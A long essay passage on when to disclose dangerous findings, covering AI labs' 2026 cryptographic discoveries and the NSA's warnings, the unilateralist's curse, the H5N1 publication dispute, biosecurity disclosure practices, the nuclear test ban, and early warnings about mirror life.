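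Publication still carried some risk, since attackers can build on published proofs as easily as designers can, and CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. CIRG nevertheless welcomed the research and advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also asked AI companies to reveal which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried. According to Coin Insider, CIRG member Chris Peikert had argued ten days earlier that unsuccessful attacks are also informative, and that uncertainty about them could lead people to abandon sound methods.

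Critics objected more to the two weeks before publication than to the publication itself. Anthropic had given drafts to several cryptographers on 16 November, and to the American government. Rumours then spread that an AI company had broken the encryption behind online banking. On 29 November a man who said he had seen the main paper posted a digital fingerprint of its title, a string of characters that should not reveal the original. He had not added random text to the title first, so other people could test guesses against the fingerprint, and the title was public by the next morning. The same weekend, an Anthropic engineer shared the new panel's website, and readers concluded that a disaster was coming. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, noted the irony that a group formed to give measured advice had fuelled the speculation.

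In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders to reassure the public. Anthropic could have prevented much of the alarm by announcing on 16 November that it had a theoretical result with no practical effect, but it would have needed to be sure of this first. In July, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened cipher. Claude had needed about a week to develop the method, and two researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Two weeks of outside review seems short by comparison.

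### Announcing a weakness without naming it

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's secrets and intercepts those of other countries, warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption now in use. It called these discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", and told the operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other American agencies said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two statements are compatible if an attack is possible in principle but still too expensive for most purposes.

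Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves three days later. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

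They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said they looked for such weaknesses to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time to act. They said less about why they were withholding the methods, but Prince had given the obvious reason on 1 December, before the government's warning. He told Nolan that any result compromising modern encryption would be too sensitive to publish straight away, and that experts would have to review it and share it carefully with critical parties.

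The post-quantum standards already provide a defence against the unnamed weaknesses because they rely on different mathematics, but installing them everywhere will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027. An executive order had already brought the American government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

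If protection takes about four years and is ready by the end of 2030, the invented numbers from the timing example give a total of 9.6, slightly better than with no warning. If it takes nine years, the total is 14.1. The real numbers are unknown, but full publication would have been much riskier here than for HAWK, which nobody had to replace.

Cloudflare said that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Devices are harder to upgrade. Many contain built-in codes that check whether their software is genuine, and the NSA warned that these may be impossible to change after purchase, so owners may have to replace the hardware, much as with the master-key locks. The agency told operators to list every system that depends on the old methods and to isolate and monitor those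 they can't fix at once.

Even a prompt replacement would not protect messages recorded before it. The NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted messages so that they can read them once they have the means. The damage from those recordings depends on whether an attacker ever obtains the method, which is a further reason to withhold it. It is also a reason to warn people early, because the sooner they switch to the new encryption, the fewer messages an adversary will be able to read later.

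Withholding the details harmed defenders less than it would have with a software flaw, which a programmer can't repair without knowing where it is. An organisation can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing which of its old methods is weak. But the lack of detail made it harder to judge how urgent the matter was. Bitcoin, which uses the older kind of encryption, fell by as much as 14% on 3 December. Infosecurity Magazine connected the NSA's warning with the lattice papers, although Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that a US official had said the warning concerned a different discovery. Independent cryptographers also can't check whether the danger is as limited as the companies say. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's cyber security centre, told organisations with sensitive data to speed up their plans but keep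 a measured approach.

### Whether to stop looking

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appeared to be continuing the research, and they cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had just argued against such a pause.

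Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, particularly when others need time to prepare, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her reputation or motives.

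The events of that week partly support her view. Two rival companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that other groups with similar models could find them too. If so, a pause would mostly delay the defenders. For the same reason, withholding methods protects people only until someone else discovers them.

Theft is a problem for her argument, because a state that can't yet find a weakness may be able to steal the details from a company that has. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or slightly below the third level of the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale. That is enough to resist ordinary criminals, but not foreign intelligence services. The companies say they have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security. Research that a spy might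 steal adds little danger if a rival is only a few months behind, and it gives defenders a useful head start. But if the rival is many years behind, the research could create the threat it is meant to prevent.

### What the bare announcement tells a capable state

A mathematician may spend a career looking for an efficient attack that does not exist. The announcement removed much of the doubt about whether such attacks exist by revealing that encryption now in use has weaknesses and that AI models of 2026 can find them. Two companies succeeded separately, which makes a lucky accident less likely. This knowledge is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and it matters most to a state in the Goldilocks zone, with the experts and computers to exploit a weakness it hasn't yet found.

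The reassurances also narrowed down the possible reasons for the NSA's warning. On the day of the warning, the investor Nic Carter suggested two explanations, reported in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Either someone had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve one of the problems behind older encryption, or the NSA was worried about the lattice results. By ruling out any connection with the lattice papers, the companies calmed people who were adopting the new standards but also left readers with Carter's first explanation. Carter may have missed other explanations, but a foreign intelligence agency would presumably think of more of them.

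Defenders' actions can reveal information. According to Zvi, the browser makers Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older cryptographic method. They may just have been following general advice, since experts had long expected quantum computers to threaten methods of that type. But a state would notice which systems well-informed companies replaced first.

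The wording of a warning can also be informative. Dev Ojha, a cryptographer, inferred from the NSA's text that someone had found an unpublished attack that would cost "tens to hundreds of trillions of dollars" (*Is your private data safe?*, an interview with the conservative media company The Blaze, 2026). He was right that there was an unpublished result, but the cost is a guess that no official has confirmed. The possibility of such inferences makes the companies' refusal to give exact dates easier to understand, because a rival could have used the dates to estimate which generation of AI model had been good enough.

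All this is probably less useful to a major intelligence agency than to a newcomer. Such agencies have studied the same mathematical problems for decades because so many secrets depend on them. They knew where a breakthrough would be valuable without Anthropic or OpenAI telling them, although they might now spend more on looking for one. Stalin committed fully to building an atomic bomb only after the United States had used one on Hiroshima, which suggests that an announcement without a demonstration may have only a modest effect.

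The companies and the NSA also probably could not have revealed much less. Thousands of organisations have to spend money replacing systems that still work, and few would hurry without a reason. If the government had briefed them all privately, someone would almost certainly have talked, as happened with the lattice papers. If it had briefed only the largest companies, their sudden changes would have been a clue, as the missing fission papers were for Flerov. Smaller organisations would also have remained exposed without knowing it.

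The uneven deadlines are a greater weakness than anything in the announcement. A state that worked out the attack in 2029 would find little to exploit at Anthropic or OpenAI if they had kept to their plans, but it could still attack a hospital or water company working towards a 2035 deadline.

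## How biologists decide what to say about dangerous pathogens

Nobody can replace the human immune system the way an organisation can replace a weak encryption method, so protecting people against a newly described virus may take a vaccine. Scientists have to develop and test it, factories have to produce it, and billions of people have to accept it. The delay between a warning and a defence is usually much longer in biology than in software, and for some threats the defence may never arrive.

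A finding also stays public as technology changes. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists put online when nobody could build a virus from a written sequence, so publication seemed to carry little risk. DNA synthesis later became cheap, and the sequence was still public. A biologist deciding whether to publish has to guess what readers will be able to do with the result in ten or twenty years.

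The same result may be useful for both a vaccine and a weapon. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is not dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, and some readers feared that a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. As Lewis and colleagues recount, the Australian government decided that publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise alter a contagious virus in the same way without realising what it could create. Critics thought the paper only added to the danger. Other experts thought it helped defenders by showing that they could not rely on a vaccine alone. The paper also prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

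### How openness and secrecy can each backfire

Lewis and colleagues contrast mousepox, which shows the risk of openness, with a 2013 case in which caution seems to have done harm. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Because they believed there was no treatment, they asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed. This kept the sequence from would-be poisoners, but also from most of the laboratories that could have worked on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually obtained the bacterium and found that an existing antitoxin worked, so the danger had been overstated and secrecy had made the mistake harder to find.

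Lewis and colleagues would set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox result than the toxin sequence, because the worst case for mousepox was smallpox that could overcome the vaccine, which they consider a threat to civilisation. The likely worst case for the new toxin was a frightening but limited attack, since even states with weapons programmes have struggled to spread toxins widely enough to cause mass casualties.

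The right choice also depends on who is likely to use the information, and Lewis and colleagues consider the people who produce it as well as the attackers. The biologists who make a discovery are best placed to withhold it, but they also lose the most by doing so, because universities seldom give tenure for unpublished work. Even those who would never misuse a finding therefore have strong reasons to publish it.

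Lewis and colleagues judge how much a finding would help an attacker by comparing a weapon to a puzzle. One piece is less dangerous when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous. That piece may be a general technique or a practical skill rather than a striking experimental result. They also recommend caution when the size of a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it could do far more harm than overestimating it. This advice would have favoured withholding the toxin sequence, though withholding it looks like a mistake in hindsight. But they add that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable, and in the toxin case a few more laboratories with access to the sequence could have provided it.

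### Harms from sharing and from silence

Crawford and colleagues list harms from both sharing information and withholding it. Sharing can give malicious people ideas or instructions, and it can also encourage people who are merely reckless. In 1997 a lethal rabbit virus began to spread in New Zealand after the government refused permission to use it for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it. The farmers had no wish to hurt anyone, but they overrode a decision that regulators made for the whole country.

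If the first people to warn of a danger exaggerate it or seem disreputable, officials may dismiss the subject and keep dismissing it when someone brings stronger evidence. Crawford and colleagues call this "idea inoculation".

Dangerous work can continue when researchers keep quiet about it, because nobody who would object knows. In 1972 a graduate student told other students about her laboratory's plan to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist then warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, about a risk the laboratory had not fully thought through. Two years later American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments of this kind, and in February 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California set guidelines for resuming them. If the student had kept quiet, the warning might have come much later.

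Secrecy can also hide a project's purpose from the people working on it, who might refuse to continue if they knew what it was. It discourages newcomers too, because a talented graduate who finds no public discussion of the worst biological risks may conclude that nobody takes them seriously and choose another career.

The lists do not show which side outweighs the other, and many of the examples are invented. In a reply to the post, Gregory Lewis also doubted that fear of inspiring attackers explains most of the silence. He wrote that biosecurity involves governments, companies and scientists with long-standing disputes, and that a clumsy newcomer could alienate people whose help is essential. One of the post's writers answered that people had repeatedly cut short even careful conversations about disease, and that many of them seemed to understand the word "infohazard" better than the biology.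 Both may be right. If so, some of the discretion that looks like protection against terrorists is ordinary diplomacy, and security is a weaker reason to accept its drawbacks.

### One optimist among twenty

A decision to withhold a finding is only as strong as the least cautious person who could publish it. Suppose that 20 researchers have each noticed the same harmful idea, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is the remainder:

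1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

| Researchers who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world, no one is unusually careless, and mistakes are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The problem still arises because one optimistic mistake is enough to release the information, and cautious colleagues cannot take it back.

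The figure of 64% for 20 people assumes that they err independently. Researchers who share the same training and read the same journals will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure down towards 5%. It also depends on how many people have the idea, which nobody can know if they are all keeping quiet.

An example from nuclear weapons shows how the unilateralist's curse can work. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy out of public control, though they accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether the magazine was wrong, but its judgement overrode that of all four governments.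 In biology, Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the curse explained why scientists had recreated an extinct relative of smallpox when 99 out of 100 colleagues might have chosen not to.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer to a group by following existing laws or customs, holding a majority vote, or at least imagining how such a vote would go. In the example of 20 researchers, the chance that 11 or more independently make the same mistake is less than one in a billion. Someone who can't consult the others can compensate with a wider margin of safety, which should grow with the number of people who could act.

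National rules only partly solve the problem, because the most permissive country may decide for all the others. If publication is put to a vote, it is hard to decide who should take part. If only those able to publish can vote, the result may favour publication, since people who thought the work unwise may never have learned how to do it.

Deferring to the group can block useful findings if the group is too timid. Suppose that publishing a finding would do more good than harm, but caution is so fashionable that each of the 20 researchers has only a 40% chance of recognising this. A majority would approve publication about 13% of the time. If each researcher were free to publish alone, the finding would almost certainly come out. Requiring unanimity would be even worse than majority rule, because a single pessimist could block publication.

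Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critique of the idea, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that in earlier centuries the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority. They suspect that modern science needs that correction less because it rewards originality. Their argument seems more plausible for a dangerous virus than for a government scandal, because a mistaken leak about a war can do great damage but doesn't give strangers the means to start an epidemic.

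### The dispute over altered bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018, 454 died. The true death rate is probably lower, because people with mild illness often do not see a doctor. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. Both had used ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier had submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka his to Nature.

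American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board, which the government had set up after the anthrax letters of 2001, could only give advice, and journals had ignored official advice before. In 2005 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a study of a hypothetical attack on the American milk supply although federal health officials had asked it not to, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012).

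The board wanted to tell the world that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus without explaining how to make one. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) called the recommendation non-binding and promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing details. The American government had only made a request, although Crawford and colleagues later wrote that it and the Dutch government had banned the papers. The journals and scientists reluctantly agreed, and *Science* insisted on a written plan for sharing the details with researchers who needed them.

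Nobody produced a workable plan. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 more transmissible. They eventually extended the pause to a year. In February scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The American government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers.

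On 30 March the board reversed itself. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term. They thought the results could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and feared that countries where H5N1 circulated would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding information relevant to their health.

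The six dissenters read the same paper and concluded that Fouchier's viruses were still dangerous and that his results could help someone misuse them soon. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve along a different path, they argued, so looking for the laboratory changes could distract health officials from more important ones, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. One of the dissenters was David Relman, who in 2026 asked The New York Times to withhold details of a chatbot's plan for a biological attack.

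Another board member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that the meeting had been "one-sided". According to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, he objected that officials had told the board how valuable the results were for surveillance without describing how poor that surveillance was. A briefing on its weaknesses would have tested the majority's main argument for publication.

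The board's official reasons also omit a practical problem. Ken Berns, a member, told Holtcamp that the government had found no good way to get the details to people abroad who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. Withholding details for security reasons would have brought the papers under export-control laws, making them even harder to share. According to CTV News, one member said the board would have preferred to keep its first recommendation but had concluded that it was not feasible. So the vote was partly a choice between telling everyone and telling hardly anyone, because the compromise the board had wanted was unavailable.

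Collins (2012) accepted the board's advice on behalf of the American government on 19 April, in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get a permit normally used for exporting technology with military uses. He applied under protest, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), and Science published his paper in June.

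Months of argument had drawn worldwide attention to the experiments before either paper appeared. The board could hardly have kept them secret, since Fouchier had already described his work in Malta. An earlier review could have prevented much of the publicity. No known attack has used either paper, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because attacks with engineered viruses are so rare. It is just as hard to show that publication prevented a pandemic.

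### Reviewing research before it starts

After the dispute, American officials tried to identify dangerous work before anyone had results to publish. A policy issued in March 2012 covered federally funded research on 15 pathogens and toxins. If a project was likely to have one of seven worrying effects, such as making a germ spread more easily, the funder had to review it further and could refuse to pay. The flu experiments would have needed this review, since they involved a listed pathogen and at least one of the seven effects.

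A stricter framework for H5N1 followed in 2013, requiring officials above the funding agency to approve certain experiments. One condition was that the same virus could plausibly arise naturally. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers this the most important condition. If a virus would never arise naturally, studying it offers little protection, and the research itself becomes the most likely source of an outbreak. Epstein criticises the government's 2024 policy for dropping the condition. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy and to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until then.

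Early review should take less effort than its opponents fear. In a survey Holtcamp describes, an initial screening of 3,444 progress reports that scientists sent to NIH in 2009 flagged only 2.9% as having potential for misuse. Journals were poorly prepared to catch what funders missed. Of 155 life-science journals that answered another survey, only 7.7% had a written policy for papers with potential for misuse, and one editor who had handled such papers had never heard the term "dual use". *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) proposes scoring the risk of misuse before release to give reviewers a more consistent method.

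For a few hazards, scientists can have the discussion even earlier. In December 2024, some warned about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, before anyone could make one.

### General language and restricted data

People who discuss biological threats often try to leave out whatever an attacker could use. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), written for a course on pandemics, advises students not to invent new ways of causing harm. They can instead discuss well-known historical cases or an imaginary virus with unspecified biology. It also tells them to consult more experienced people before publishing, because one person can release an idea that 24 others have kept to themselves.

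This approach works best when the defence doesn't depend on the details of the threat. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt would help against many germs, so people can argue for them without naming the most dangerous germ.

Bakerlee and Alexanian use an invented example to show why even a short delay could be valuable. Suppose one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publishing it now would lengthen the period of danger from 20 years to 30 and increase the total risk by 2.5%. They call this 2.5 percentage points, but that would be right only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. A total risk of 10% would rise to 10.25%.

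The example also assumes that nobody ever develops a defence. If defenders needed 15 years after learning of the design, the danger would last 15 years whether it was published now or in ten years. But if a few specialists learned of it privately now and the public learned of it in ten years, the danger would last only five. The case for telling specialists early is therefore much stronger than the case for telling nobody, and Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that careful disclosure to people who could develop countermeasures is sometimes right.

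Biologists can also publish a study while restricting access to its most sensitive data. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in Science about a weakness in the software that companies use to check orders for synthetic DNA. The team had told governments and screening companies first, and developers had improved the software. The team left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper and entrusted them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that reviews each request for access. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had called for a mechanism like this in 2012. The Microsoft team benefited from having an organisation willing to run one, and from the weakness being in software, which is much easier to fix than a population's lack of immunity.

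Developers of AI for biology can restrict a model's training data as well as who uses it. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on DNA and released in February 2025, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. Early in 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, recommended that only verified users get access to the riskier tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* But most such tools are already open source, and their developers cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Transformer also cites a study by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which found that the tools with more potential for misuse were just as likely to be open as the safer ones, which suggests that developers do not yet choose what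 to release on the basis of risk.

### Laboratory skill and trusted insiders

Some specialists think that biologists worry too much about information, because written instructions leave out much of what an experiment requires. Experienced scientists also rely on tacit knowledge, which they often can't explain, to notice that a culture looks wrong or to rescue a failed step. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall argued in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that recreating viruses of this family would remain technically challenging, which would rule out some attackers, even after the horsepox team published its work.

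Al-Qaeda's failures fit this view, since Zawahiri had books and journals but struggled to find someone who could do the work. In a 2026 study that Transformer describes, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 chatbot or the ordinary internet, and only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks. But skill may be becoming less of a barrier. In 2025 an AI model outscored 94% of expert virologists in a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and Crawford and colleagues expect automation to make knowledge the main obstacle.

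The importance of skill is also a weaker argument for openness than it first appears, because a trained scientist may be able to use a result that they could not have discovered. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist using AI would be more likely to succeed than an untrained person using the same AI. But few scientists want to hurt anyone. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

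Restricting access does little to stop such an insider, who may have the right qualifications and a plausible reason to ask for the data. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist in the government's defence programme. Secrecy can even protect an insider by leaving fewer people who might notice something wrong. Crawford and colleagues point out that investigators traced the salmonella poisonings in Oregon to the Rajneesh cult only after one of the cult's leaders publicly asked for an investigation of its laboratory.

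Well-meaning insiders also need scrutiny. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid, whom Holtcamp quotes, warned that scientists generally lack the training to judge the security risks of publishing. Governments may also keep relevant facts from them. For example, neither the mousepox researchers nor their journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox, so they could not fully assess how someone might misuse their paper. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University and a critic of the flu experiments, thinks that researchers will disregard the public interest if left to themselves and that outsiders should oversee them.

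The American rules give outsiders that role only when the government funds the research. Epstein notes that the 2024 policy, like those before it, does not cover privately funded research, and that extending it to such work would require new regulations or a new law.

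## What public warnings have achieved and what they have cost

Legislators could extend the American rules on dangerous research to private laboratories, but they seldom act on dangers their voters have never heard of. People who favour open discussion base their case on problems like this. A vaccine stockpile needs money every year, a treaty needs ratification, and a halt to research needs the agreement of people whose careers depend on that research. Private briefings are of little use when the only people who know about a weapons programme are those who want the weapon, because nobody else has a say in whether the programme continues.

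A law or treaty can also hinder attackers who would have had the idea without the warning, so a warning that leads to one may do good long after the publicity ends. But governments sometimes give up weapons for reasons unrelated to the protests taking place at the time. How much credit publicity deserves for each success depends on what it added to the other causes.

### Fallout and the test ban

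On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 of the crew fell ill, and one died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

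Scientists then showed people elsewhere that the tests affected them too. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year a citizens' committee in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that builds up in bones and teeth. The first results, published in November 1961, showed that levels had risen among children born in the early 1950s. That month, an estimated 50,000 women demonstrated against testing in about 60 American cities.

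In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. One motive was the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both superpowers ten months earlier. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he gave fallout as one of four reasons for it, alongside easing tension, keeping more countries from getting the bomb and slowing the arms race.

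The influence of the protests is easiest to see in what the treaty covered. It banned the tests that put strontium into children's teeth but still allowed underground tests. There was also a technical reason for this. Governments could detect atmospheric tests from far away, but disagreement over how many inspections they needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes had held up a complete ban for years. Public fear of fallout made a partial ban worth having, even though it would do little to slow the arms race. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reportedly gave more credit to the protesters and Pauling than to the government's arms control specialists for moving Kennedy towards the treaty.

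Publicity also helped get the treaty ratified. Early letters to Congress were heavily against it, so Kennedy encouraged a citizens' campaign to support it. By September, polls showed about four in five Americans in favour, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Research on fallout revealed some information about the weapons. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out the general design of the Bikini bomb from Japanese scientists' measurements of its debris. Soviet scientists could have done the same, but they could still have collected their own debris if the Japanese measurements had been kept secret.

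### Dead sheep and the American germ programme

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after the US Army tested a nerve agent nearby. That year the journalist Seymour Hersh published a book on the country's chemical and biological weapons, and in February 1969 a television documentary prompted a congressman, Richard McCarthy, to demand answers from the Pentagon. Americans then learned that the army planned to move old chemical weapons across the country by train and sink them at sea. In July newspapers reported a nerve agent leak at an American base on Okinawa. By then President Nixon had ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, and in November he renounced biological weapons.

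Nearly all these scandals involved chemical weapons, which Nixon kept, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. If public anger had determined his decision, he would more likely have given up nerve agents and kept biological weapons, which had caused little publicly known trouble. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes the arguments that mattered inside the government. Biological weapons were unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, also argued that American research could show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale.

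Publicity probably prompted the review, and Nixon then relied on a private assessment to decide what to give up. Prompting the review was valuable because, according to Nixon, no president had ever ordered a thorough review of the subject, although the programme dated from the Second World War. Without the sheep incident and the newspaper coverage, the programme could have continued for years simply because nobody senior had a reason to look at it.

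The controversy had no such effect in the Soviet Union, where citizens did not know about their country's germ programme and so could not embarrass their government over it as American voters could. Soviet leaders expanded the programme while signing the treaty that banned it. Public pressure can therefore disarm the more open side first. The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons in 1969 because it had other weapons, but this objection would be more serious if the open side were giving up its only defence.

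### How biologists came to warn against mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody can make one yet, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Immune systems and bacteria-killing viruses recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop it.

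Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out this danger in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, and an article in *Wired* raised it again in 2010. Neither warning had much effect. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in February 2019 at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects that the US National Science Foundation could fund, and chose mirror bacteria. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to produce long-lasting drugs. John Glass, a synthetic cell researcher who attended, recalled that the group included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation awarded $4 million that year for work towards mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

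Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying the risk at about the same time with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was compiling research on biological catastrophes. Over dinner in February 2022, he described his worries to David Relman, who had voted ten years earlier against publishing Fouchier's bird flu paper. Esvelt hoped Relman would find a mistake, but neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he asked could find one.

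By late 2023 a larger group was trying to prove that mirror life would be harmless. It included Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist who had shared the 2019 grant. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was unconcerned at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he realised that the cells that detect invaders and trigger antibody production might not detect a mirror bacterium at all.

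In the second half of 2024, members of the group privately briefed the White House, American defence officials, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders. In December, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in which they wrote that most of them had started out sceptical and that some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. They now thought that nobody should do so without compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects and governments to prevent production of a few essential components. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules and most work on synthetic cells to continue.

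### Why they advertised the idea

The group published a 299-page technical report alongside the article, in which it explained why it had gone public. It accepted that it was drawing attention to something destructive, and did not think publicity was always the best way to deal with a threat. In this case, it argued that scientists had to know about the danger to avoid it. If nobody objected, well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually, and might make them hardier for convenience.

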